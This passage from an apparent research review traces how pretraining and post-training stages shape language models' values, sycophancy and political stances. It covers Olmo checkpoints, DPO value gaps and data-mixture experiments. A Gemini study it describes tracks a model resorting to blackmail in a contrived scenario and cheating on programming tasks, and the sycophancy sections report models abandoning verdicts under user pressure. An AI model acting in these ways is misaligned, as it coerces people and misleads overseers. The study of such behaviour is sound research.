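*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found more continuity inside the model. It measured how strongly individual attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text, contribute to agreeing with a user. The base and post-trained versions shared seven of their ten most influential heads in the earlier part of the process and nine of ten in the later part. The top early heads had an average effect of 0.116 after post-training, more than double the 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

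Separating the types of cue makes the two studies easier to reconcile. In Gupta and colleagues' four typical base models, a user's suggested answer improved the probe's score by 0.17 compared with the same questions without the cue. Five other types of cue, such as misleading facts and wrongly answered examples, improved it by only 0.03 on average. Pretraining may teach a model to represent what a user believes, and post-training then makes that belief much more likely to change the answer.

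In these four families, the behaviour itself appeared mostly after post-training. Meta, Google, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI all ended up with models that often give in, so separate recipes moved different base models in the same direction. Post-training didn't do the same for the choices between norms and preferences or for the moral distinctions. An investigator therefore has to repeat the matched comparison for each value instead of relying on a general rule about pretraining or post-training.

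### Assistant text in the pretraining data

A base model can learn from post-trained models through its pretraining data. Qwen2.5, the exception in the table, is a documented case. Earlier Qwen assistants helped filter and write its pretraining data.

Suppose a clean base model scores 50 on a value question and post-training raises the score to 80. The developer then adds text written by the post-trained model to the next base model's pretraining data, and that base model scores 70. Post-training raises it to 80 again. Comparing the second pair would credit pretraining with 20 of the 30 points, although all 30 originally came from the first model's post-training.

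Contamination from a shared teacher can also make base models from different companies agree. An investigator might wrongly attribute this agreement to human-written text.

The choice of model pairs affects what a comparison can show. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) describes a comparison of Qwen2.5-32B with its post-trained version, using the same scenarios, prompts, value definitions and judge for both. According to the paper, results from one model family can't support general conclusions about pretraining. A value found in the Qwen2.5 base model also may not have come from human text.

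An assistant can influence a base model even if the developer removes all chatbot transcripts from the corpus. When an assistant filters web pages, people may have written every page that remains, but the assistant's judgments still determine which opinions and styles the base model learns from. The investigator needs to know how the developer selected the data as well as who wrote it.

Older base models were trained on less text from other language models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes OpenAI's davinci-002 as the last model not trained on such text, and found that its writing closely resembled human writing on a measure where most other models failed. But older models tend to be less capable, so a difference between old and new base models could have several causes.

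Contamination doesn't seem to have turned recent base models into assistants in every respect. Binz and colleagues found that the gap between base and post-trained models in how well they predicted people's responses grew over time. The standardized difference was 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. If contamination had turned the base models into assistants in every respect, and post-training had stayed the same, the gap should have shrunk. More intensive post-training could have hidden some contamination, but the newer base models also predicted people's responses better than the older ones.

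## Following open models through documented training stages

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version treats all the training in between as one step. A few developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, along with the data for each stage. An investigator can ask every checkpoint the same questions about values and see when the answers changed.

Suppose a model picks lower poverty over the $500,000 in 60% of tries as a base model, 62% after SFT and 90% after preference optimization. Three claims about the last jump need different evidence:

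- **The change happened during preference optimization.** The checkpoint scores are enough to show this.
- **The preference data lean the same way.** The investigator can check by counting the pairs in which the preferred response is more modest about money.
- **Those pairs caused the change.** The investigator has to remove them, rerun preference optimization from the same SFT checkpoint and find that the score stays near 62%.

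### What each open suite can test

Researchers can use **Pythia** to see when a pattern appears during pretraining and whether it depends on model size. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight base models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on an English text collection called the Pile, and eight more trained on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, the models trained on the same text in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints, and a published tool reconstructs the text used at every step. Pythia has no post-trained versions.

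**PolyPythias** (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models differ by chance. The researchers retrained five small Pythia models with nine new seeds each, the numbers that fix a run's initial weights and the order of its text, for a total of ten runs at each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On multiple-choice science questions, chance-corrected agreement between runs settled at a κ of about 0.5. Two lineages that agree at that level may therefore differ no more than two runs of one recipe, although larger models might agree more. Gender bias scores also varied widely between seeds, which the researchers attribute to unreliable tests.

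**DataDecide** (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) varies the pretraining text across 1,050 base models, covering 25 corpora, 14 model sizes and three seeds. Some corpora differ in a single ingredient, such as whether they include Reddit. The largest models have only 1 billion parameters, and only at that size did all three seeds finish training. For accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests, the ranking of corpora at 150 million parameters correctly predicted about 80% of pairwise comparisons at 1 billion, but value scores may carry over less well. Researchers also use PolyPythias and DataDecide to test distillation.

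**OLMo** is the best suite for separating the stages of post-training. The first release, described in *OLMo* (2024), had more than 500 pretraining checkpoints, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) added models with up to 32 billion parameters. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public checkpoints for six second- and third-generation models, taken after SFT, after direct preference optimization (DPO) and at the end of post-training.

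Ettinger and colleagues also trained different versions of Olmo 3 from the same 7-billion-parameter base model: a reasoning version (Think), a version that answers directly (Instruct) and several RL-Zero versions that went straight to reinforcement learning. Researchers can use the RL-Zero versions to see how a base model changes when it never imitates example responses in post-training, although its mid-training data did include some.

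Researchers can use **Apertus** to test whether a result from OLMo holds for another developer's models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two Swiss models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the pretraining data is not in English. The developers aligned the models on controversial topics separately from standard ones and wrote a Swiss AI Charter, so their recipe differs from OLMo's in ways that could well affect values. But the public checkpoints do not cover every step of post-training.

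### Olmo 3's values from stage to stage

For *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels ran their test of 265 values on Olmo 3 7B Instruct at five points: the base model, the model after SFT on the Think data, after SFT on the Instruct data, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. They turned the wins and losses between values into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that value v beats value w is

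P(v beats w) = e^s(v) / (e^s(v) + e^s(w))

A value that scores 1 point more than another should win 73% of the comparisons between them. Such scores describe some models better than others. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* used them, with a longer list of values, to predict comparisons left out of the fit. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok 4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing.

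Olmo's base model ranked safety-related values low, as expected from a model that goes along with almost any request. SFT on the Instruct data, which includes examples written for safety, raised values such as age-appropriateness and sensitivity to trauma. DPO then lowered them and raised others, such as luxury, goal orientation and sexual freedom. Comparing only the base model with the finished assistant would have hidden much of this change, because the increases from SFT and the decreases from DPO partly cancelled out.

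The first round of SFT changed the ranking less, and reinforcement learning changed it least. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the Instruct version's reinforcement learning used only tasks with checkable answers. The Think version's reinforcement learning also included open-ended chat judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally leaves values unchanged.

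Knowing that the fall happened during DPO also doesn't show whether the recipe or a teacher caused it. The Instruct version's DPO data extend a pipeline that pairs a stronger model's response with a weaker one's. Olmo could have become less cautious because its developers wanted a more helpful assistant, or because the stronger model happened to refuse less often than the weaker one.

### Predicting a change from the data

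Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, tested whether they could have predicted the effect of DPO before running it. They worked in four steps:

1. For each preference pair, they subtracted the model's internal activations on the rejected response from those on the preferred response.
2. For each value, they used example responses to find a direction in the same activation space.
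3. They computed how far the average preference pair pointed in each value's direction, and ranked the values by the result.
4. They compared this ranking with the changes that DPO actually produced.

The rank correlation was 0.741, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The method needs no training, but it needs the SFT checkpoint as well as the dataset, since the activations come from that model. Most of what it predicted was a single change, Olmo becoming less inclined to refuse, which moved many of the 265 values at once.

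The longer study found cases where the method fails. In a dataset called HH-Harmless, the preferred responses are safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicts a safer model. But even the preferred responses are much less safe than Olmo's own, and training on them made Olmo less safe. The effect of a dataset depends on the model that learns from it, which is a problem for any attempt to infer a model's values from its training data.

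Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried a harder version of the task in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained four base models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families separately on each of 49 values and measured how each run shifted the model on other values. The best activation-based methods predicted these shifts with a rank correlation of 0.45, while comparing written descriptions of the values gave 0.05. The highest score a method of this kind could reach was about 0.89.

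Olmo and Qwen models also represented the relations between values in much the same way. Liu and colleagues computed the similarity between every pair of 66 values inside each model, and the resulting tables correlated at 0.84 on average between models. Similar data may therefore have similar side effects in different companies' models. The tables don't show which values a model prioritizes, so the correlation is not yet evidence that the base models share a ranking.

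### Political content in the data and in the models

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the opinions in training data with those of the resulting models. They sampled documents from Olmo 3 7B's pretraining, mid-training, SFT and DPO data, and from the pretraining data of Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B. They used language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 in the pretraining and mid-training data, 4.5 in the DPO data and 6.3 in the SFT data.

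For a finer comparison, a language model judged whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter limits on migration. A dataset's stance on a policy is

(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

so 300 documents in favour and 100 against give +0.5. To measure the models' stances, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, with varied wording. They then correlated the eight stances of each model with the eight stances of its data.

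| Model | Training data | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Pretraining | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Mid-training | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT | SFT | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | DPO | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, finished | DPO | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2 base | Pretraining | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia base | Pretraining | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

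The average is 0.88. Since the correlation was already high for the base model, Ceron and colleagues suggest that pretraining establishes the match between data and model. They describe their correlations as "associative rather than causal".

The correlations can't show which stage is responsible, because the data for every stage lean toward similar opinions. The four pretraining and mid-training datasets correlate at 0.96 on average. If Olmo's pretraining data and Falcon2's correlate at that level, Olmo's base model must mathematically correlate at 0.77 or more with Falcon2's data, which it never trained on. Similarly, a model that got all its opinions from SFT would still match the pretraining data well.

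Eight policies are also too few to rank the stages. The intervals for 0.91 and 0.96 overlap almost completely, and the eight policies come close to measuring one thing. The models and datasets mostly support the four left-leaning policies and oppose three right-leaning ones. Here are invented stances on four policies:

| Policy | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded social welfare | +0.5 | +0.7 |
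| Expanded environmental protection | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Liberal economic policy | −0.7 | −0.5 |

The correlation is 0.95, but only because the data and the model both lean left. If we reword the last two policies so that supporting them is the left-leaning answer, all the minus signs disappear and the correlation becomes −1, because the model leans left least on the policies where the data leans left most.

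To tell the stages apart, an investigator needs policies on which the stages' training data differ. Ceron and colleagues found one candidate in law and order, where the DPO data showed a clearer stance than most of the other datasets, yet Olmo's own stance stayed weak after DPO. This is slight evidence against DPO as the source of Olmo's opinions, but one policy isn't enough to settle the question.

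The study is more informative about what different developers' models share. Ceron and colleagues chose the three families because their training datasets don't overlap, and excluded Apertus because it shares two large datasets with Olmo 3. The families still mostly leaned the same way, although Pythia slightly favoured restricting migration. Models may therefore form similar opinions without training on the same documents, as long as their documents come from a similar mix. However, the researchers counted overlap by dataset. Falcon2's data and most of Olmo's come from Common Crawl, so the same web pages could appear in both.

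### Sycophancy in 29 lineages

Most of these stage-by-stage results come from Olmo 3 alone. The widest study of training stages so far, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, October 2026), tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 29 of which allowed a comparison between the base model and the finished assistant. But it measured sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user who offers no new evidence.

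Huang and Cai's main test uses 240 short moral accounts. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They write the model's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in half the trials and "acceptable" in the other half. The user then states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Capitulation is how much more likely the model is to switch verdicts after the opposing opinion than after the neutral remark.

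The average amount of capitulation usually predated post-training, but it rose at different points:

- In Olmo 3 7B, it jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 in the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mix.
- In K2-Horizon 3.7B, it was already present at the first public checkpoint.
- In Apertus 8B, it stayed low through pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 with SFT.

Capitulation typically changed by only 0.11 from base model to finished assistant, rising in some lineages and falling in others. This seems to contradict Gupta and colleagues' finding that most base models rarely gave in, but they gave the cue with the question, before the model had committed to an answer, whereas Huang and Cai measure whether a model abandons a verdict already in the conversation. A base model may also abandon a verdict more easily when someone else wrote it. Huang and Cai cite another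 study in which base models seldom gave up their own correct answers under a bare challenge, while post-trained models did so more often.

The jump in Olmo could come from the assistant text in its mid-training data. But mid-training changed many kinds of data at once, so the timing alone doesn't show that the assistant text caused it.

Huang and Cai then asked which accounts each model gives way on. They predicted the finished assistant's pattern across the 240 accounts from an earlier checkpoint, first using only that checkpoint's verdicts without pressure, and then adding its own pattern of capitulation. The score is the share of the remaining error that the added pattern removes:

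I = 1 − (squared error with the pattern) / (squared error without it)

The median I for the 29 base models was 0.03, meaning a 3% reduction in error, and the highest was 0.31. For the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models, SFT checkpoints scored between 0.39 and 0.89. In most lineages with a DPO stage, the DPO checkpoint predicted most of the final pattern. The part of the pattern that this score measures therefore emerges almost entirely during post-training.

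Assistants built on the same base model also switched their answers in response to different considerations. In the peanut case, the user's opinion raised the chance of a switch from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For predicting Tülu 3 8B, which has the same base model, using its own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while using another assistant from that base model removed 19%. The exception was the RL-Zero versions of Olmo, which their base model predicted with scores from 0.33 to 0.94. This suggests that the new patterns come from SFT and DPO data.

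Part of the contrast between a model's own checkpoints and its relatives may be trivial, because a DPO checkpoint is nearly the finished model. The reinforcement learning that followed usually changed the pattern little. Huang and Cai's intervals also cover variation between accounts but not between training runs. If someone repeated the same SFT and DPO with new seeds, the assistant might give way on a different set of accounts, which would suggest that the pattern depends more on the particular run than on the training recipe.

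Sycophancy is only a partial proxy for values. Huang and Cai designed their score to exclude the part of the data closest to values, which is which acts a model calls wrong when nobody presses it. On the moral accounts, these unpressured verdicts explained a median of 71% of the variation in how a model responded to an opposing opinion, and the score of 0.03 reflects only the rest. A base model could therefore pass most of its moral judgments on to the models trained from it and still score near zero.

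Unlike the sycophancy results, political opinions in Olmo kept the same direction from the base model to the finished assistant. But the caution about averages from the sycophancy study still applies. Two checkpoints can have the same average score and respond differently to most questions, so an investigator should track each question through training as well as the mean.

### From influential documents to causes

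Training-data attribution tries to find the examples behind a behaviour by estimating how much each one influenced an answer. *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace* (2026), an article from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes a study in which Matlin and Chakraborty sampled about 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data and estimated each sampled document's influence on four tests. Answers about social situations depended unusually heavily on literature, customer support and other writing about people dealing with one another.

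Influence scores are estimates, so Matlin and Chakraborty checked them by making Olmo "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category. Its social reasoning score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. That comparison is needed because unlearning anything might damage a model. The result supports the claim that the influential documents contributed to Olmo's social reasoning ability, although altering a finished model isn't the same as training one without those documents.

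A more basic limit of attribution is that every behaviour has a most influential training example, and finding it doesn't explain why examples favouring the opposite behaviour had less effect. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes a harmful change in Olmo, which began to go along with a user's psychotic beliefs after DPO. The training pair with the highest influence score favoured complying with a request, which seems to explain the change, but the pair with the lowest score favoured refusing.

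Removing or reversing some of the data and training again gives better evidence of what changed a model's values. Sun and colleagues trained Olmo's SFT checkpoint on only the safer half of a collection of chatbot conversations, and it became safer than when they used the whole collection. DPO on the less safe half of another dataset made the model less safe than DPO on the full dataset. They also swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 16,000 of Olmo's own preference pairs. Training on the swapped pairs changed the model's values more than training on the originals, and made it safer, so the SFT checkpoint's values were easier to shift in one direction than the other.

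The interpretability company Goodfire applied the same logic to the increase in harmful compliance. Ai2 (2026) reports that Goodfire traced part of the increase to pairs whose preferred response complied with a harmful request, then changed the data and tested the result. Ai2's account doesn't give the size of the effect.

The clearest demonstration that pretraining text can cause a bias comes from an older study of smaller models. Biderman and colleagues took late Pythia checkpoints and repeated the last 7% of training with the same text in the same order, except that they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. On a test of matching pronouns to occupations, the retrained models gave fewer stereotyped answers at all four sizes. The 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Because only the pronouns differed, nothing else in the text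 can explain the change.

This experiment was feasible because it repeated only a small part of pretraining. For Olmo 3 32B, training the base model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, while post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs to tune its settings. Most attempts to show cause in larger models therefore change only the training that comes after the base model.

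## Changing the post-training data while keeping the base model fixed

To test the effect of post-training data, an investigator can copy one base model, train each copy on different data and compare the resulting value profiles. All the copies start with the same weights, so pretraining alone can't explain why they end up different.

Suppose one copy chooses lower poverty over the $500,000 in 90% of tries and another does so in 70%. The values expressed in the two datasets may explain the difference, but almost any fine-tuning can shift a model's values. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) found that fine-tuning models on preferences about sports teams also changed their political answers. The changes had no clear partisan direction, with more support for both gun rights and abortion. A study therefore needs a control copy fine-tuned on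 data unrelated to the value in question.

The gap could also be due to chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.04, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.04 × √2 = 0.057. With five runs per dataset, the standard error falls to 0.04 × √(2/5) = 0.025, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.09.

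The copies should also train for the same number of steps and at the same learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Otherwise, a dataset or method may seem more influential only because its copy trained for more steps or at a higher rate.

### WildChat against Alpaca

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) applied this design to four base models: Llama 3 3B and 8B, and Qwen 3 4B and 8B. They trained one copy of each model on chatbot conversations from WildChat and another on Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and responses.

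To measure values, the researchers selected 550 questions that people in many countries had put to chatbots, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. They defined a model's value on a topic as its average probability of taking each stance.

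Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes with two numbers:

- **Drift magnitude** is the probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus its probability at the start.
- **Drift time** is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point.

Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Training it on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of supporting immigration by 0.15. The WildChat shift had a drift time of 0.09. Training on WildChat took about 6,000 steps, with a checkpoint saved every 500, so the shift was nearly complete by about the first checkpoint.

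The datasets lean the same way as the models trained on them. Among examples related to the 550 questions, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca supported the topic. Other topics and base models showed the same general pattern. But of 500 neutral WildChat examples examined more closely, 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced answer. Much of the apparent neutrality on immigration may therefore be a tendency to refuse to answer.

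The gap between 0.38 and 0.01 is too large to come from ordinary seed variation, although Bhatia and colleagues report no repeated runs. It is harder to tell which difference between the datasets caused it. WildChat has more than five times as many examples, so its models also trained for more than five times as many steps. The shift happened quickly, so the extra training is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and in which model wrote the responses.

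### The value gap in preference data

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using DPO, PPO and SimPO. PPO trains a separate reward model on the comparisons, then trains the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. SimPO is similar to DPO but doesn't use a reference model, and its training signal fades once the preferred response leads by a set margin.

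They report that the values set by SFT barely moved. Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected responses usually take nearly the same stance and differ mainly in length, tone or style. They call the difference in stance the value gap. The DPO loss shows why it matters:

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a response, π₀ is the probability a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. If both responses are neutral about immigration, making the model more neutral raises both logarithms by about the same amount. This leaves the loss almost unchanged, so DPO doesn't train the model to be more or less neutral.

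"Barely moved" is too strong for some of their results. SimPO on UltraFeedback raised support for climate action by 0.27 and for immigration by 0.18. Both increases are larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration from SFT on Alpaca. Raters who prefer full answers to refusals could cause such a shift even if they don't care about the policy.

To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues widened the gap. They took 9,453 prompts from the same two datasets and, for each, had a Qwen model write one response supporting a value and one opposing it. One version of the data always labelled the supporting response as preferred, and the other reversed the labels. The table shows the results on immigration for the smaller Llama model, after SFT on WildChat.

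| Method | Learning rate | Change in support when supporting responses were preferred | Change in opposition when opposing responses were preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0000005 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| DPO | 0.00001 | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | 0.0000005 | +0.15 | +0.02 |

DPO can therefore change a model's values considerably when the preferred and rejected responses express different values. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens stances the model already takes and only partly teaches it new ones. Fortier and colleagues concluded much the same about metaphors. The abortion results don't fit this pattern, because DPO raised opposition to abortion by 0.90 and support for it by 0.84 in the same model.

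The differences between methods are less certain, because the learning rate for DPO was 20 times that of the other two. PPO also moved values much further when it started from the Alpaca model, raising opposition to immigration by 0.37. However, the paper reports identical magnitudes for a Llama and a Qwen model in this condition, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake.

Some pairs in public preference data have a value gap, meaning that one response clearly follows a particular value better than the other. Liu and colleagues searched six public datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, for such pairs and found 4,000 for each of 49 values but too few for another 17. Training on these pairs consistently moved models towards the chosen value. In the full datasets, the same pairs are mixed with many others and may push models towards different values.

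A gap in values between two responses also has no consistent effect unless raters choose based on values. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* and conclude that preferences between responses reflect both agreement on values and other qualities of the text. Suppose each of 1,000 pairs contains one response that supports immigration and one that opposes it. If raters always choose the better-written response, each side may win about 500 times.

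If the two models that wrote Olmo 3's preference pairs differed in how readily they refuse, that value gap may also explain why DPO had a large effect on Olmo 3.

### Mixing two groups' opinions

WildChat and Alpaca differ in many ways. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* changed only the share of answers that came from each of two groups. It used American survey questions where the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. It compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else.

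For the party comparison, they set aside 100 questions for testing and wrote 25 rewordings of each of 100 other questions for training. They then built eleven versions of the training data, raising the share of Democratic answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. All eleven versions had the same prompts and the same number of examples.

The researchers trained the three base models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in five ways: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, here eight, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Every stage before the last used an even mixture, except when the researchers were testing the effect of an earlier preference.

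If a model matches the first group's most common answer on n₁ questions and the second group's on n₂, its agreement score is

Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

An agreement score (Agr) of 0.5 means the model agrees with each group equally often. The amplification score measures how far agreement goes beyond the first group's share p of the training data, toward the majority group. It equals Agr − p when p is above 0.5 and p − Agr when p is below 0.5. For example, after SFT on 60% Democratic answers, Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 0.72, so its amplification score was 0.12.

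The table shows Llama's average amplification on the party questions in percentage points, where the highest possible average is 25. The last column shows how many of eleven models with different earlier preferences no mixture in the final stage could bring back to 0.5.

| Training path | Amplification on questions covered in training | Amplification on other questions | Models that never returned to 0.5 |
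|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +13.8 | −4.7 | 0 |
| SFT, DPO | +17.9 | −2.0 | At most 2 |
| SFT, GRPO | +11.4 | −5.5 | At most 2 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +0.2 | −10.5 | 4 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +17.3 | −4.1 | 3 |

Part of the amplification comes from scoring only a model's top answer. A model that gives the Democratic answer 60% probability on every question reproduces the training mixture exactly, but its agreement score is 1. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, average amplification shrank but remained positive. It also persisted when they added five general-knowledge questions to the SFT data for every opinion question. Having models write out their reasoning before answering mostly removed the amplification.

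Across three seeds, the agreement scores typically varied by 0.01 to 0.08, far less than the difference between training on mostly Democratic and mostly Republican data. The order of the answer options mattered much more than the seed. Reversing it usually reversed the effect of the training data, so a model trained on mostly Democratic answers moved towards Republican ones. The models had apparently learned which option number to give for each question more than which opinion to favour. Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, would probably have cancelled much of the effect.

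The base models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of questions, so their leanings are unknown. The study therefore shows how mixtures and methods change a learned pattern of answers, but it is weaker evidence about values that persist in other formats.

### Which methods can undo an earlier preference

In a second experiment, the researchers trained eleven copies of Llama with SFT, one on each party mixture. The copies' agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The researchers then tried to bring each copy back to 0.5 by varying the mixture in the final stage.

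A second round of SFT worked for all eleven copies and always required a mixture that was 40% to 60% Democratic. DPO preserved more of the earlier preference. An even mixture left the copies close to it, and strongly partisan copies needed a clear majority of answers from the other party. A developer who follows biased SFT with balanced preference data could therefore leave most of the bias in place.

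GRPO can fail for a different reason. It scores each of a model's eight answers relative to the others:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of scores

If a model gives the Republican answer all eight times, every answer gets the same score and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. DPO makes this more likely by leaving models very confident in their answers, which may be why applying GRPO after DPO was the least effective way to undo a preference. Some of the other results depended on the model. When DPO came last, after SFT and GRPO, seven Qwen copies never returned to 0.5, but all eleven OLMo 2 copies did.

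The comparison favours SFT in two ways. SFT's learning rate was 40 times that of DPO and GRPO. In the three-stage paths, the first two stages both used the original mixture, so the final stage had to overcome a preference that the model had learned twice. The study is a reasonable guide to these settings, but it doesn't show that SFT is inherently better at changing values.

Two models can also reach the same agreement score through different training and respond differently to later changes, which their value profiles alone would not reveal. The researchers took Llama models that sided with Democrats after two training stages and partly removed the weight changes from the second stage. Models that had sided with Republicans after the first stage switched to the Republican answer on 59% of the questions where they had given the Democratic one, compared with 1% for models that had sided with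 Democrats all along.

### How similar data could make rival models agree

Suppose two companies pretrain on different text but use SFT examples in which the assistant usually declines to take sides on immigration. The WildChat results suggest that both models will soon do the same. If the companies then train on preference data with little value gap, the models may still largely agree afterward.

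Models can end up with similar values even if their SFT datasets don't match closely. On the education questions, Llama had an agreement score of 0.97 after DPO on 70% graduate answers, so raising the share to 100% could hardly change the result. A company whose examples are modest about money 70% of the time could end up with nearly the same assistant as one whose examples are always modest. But amplification also makes models differ more when their data fall on opposite sides of an even split. With 40% graduate answers, Llama's score was 0.22.

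Hiring different raters may not prevent this kind of convergence, because raters can only reward answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with answers from 21 models. People within each country differed widely, while the models' English answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When a model wrote four candidate answers to an everyday request, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. Asking a model for four answers representing diverse values raised the figure to 60% and made SFT, DPO and GRPO better at teaching the neglected values.

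These experiments show that post-training data can make models agree, but not that it is why released models agree. To show that, an investigator would need to know what data the developers used and retrain their base models on different data. A company can do this with its own models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* applied only the SFT stage to the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On tests of safety-related behaviour, including refusals and cheating on programming tasks, the results were very similar to those of the released models.

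Pretraining and SFT together therefore account for most of these behaviours in Gemini, and the later stages add little. The researchers warn against assuming the same of other model families. They tested behaviours, not rankings of values. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of SFT and pretraining, because they used Gemini's usual data for both.

### Separating the prompts from the author of the responses

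OpenAI models wrote the responses in both of Bhatia and colleagues' SFT datasets, GPT-3.5 for WildChat and text-davinci-003 for Alpaca. The difference between the datasets could therefore come from their teachers. Any value the two teachers share would appear in both datasets, so comparing the datasets could not reveal it.

To isolate the effect of the responses, researchers can keep the prompts fixed and change which model writes the responses. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* describes such an experiment with the Gemini 3 Flash base model. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and trained copies of the base model on different sets of responses: the original responses, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

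The study tracked three undesirable behaviours found in Gemini. Two of them, doubting that the year is 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario, persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses but not when the other models did. The third, expressing distress after repeatedly being told it was wrong, became weaker with the Olmo prompts and depended little on which model wrote the responses. Some behaviours in a model can therefore depend on the teacher and others on the prompts.

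The experiment also shows why deleting suspect examples is a poor test. Copies trained on Gemini's responses stopped doubting the date when the researchers substituted Olmo's responses for the 7% of prompts in which a date came up. Dropping those prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and role-play prompts. An investigator who only deleted the examples would have wrongly concluded that they didn't matter.

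To apply this method to WildChat, researchers would keep the users' questions and have several models from different companies, and ideally some people, write new answers. If Llama became neutral on immigration regardless of who wrote the answers, the likely cause would be the questions or the training itself. If it became neutral only when trained on GPT-3.5's answers, the cause would be GPT-3.5 as the teacher.

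## Crossing base models with post-training datasets

A factorial design trains every base model on every dataset to test whether different base models respond to the same data in the same way. Experiments on a single base model can't show this. If the resulting values vary with the dataset, similar post-training could make different developers' models agree. If they vary with the base model, two developers could use identical data and still get assistants with different values.

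The smallest version of this experiment trains two base models on each of two datasets, giving four combinations. Each combination needs several runs with different seeds, because with only one run per combination, an interaction between base model and dataset can't be distinguished from random variation between runs.

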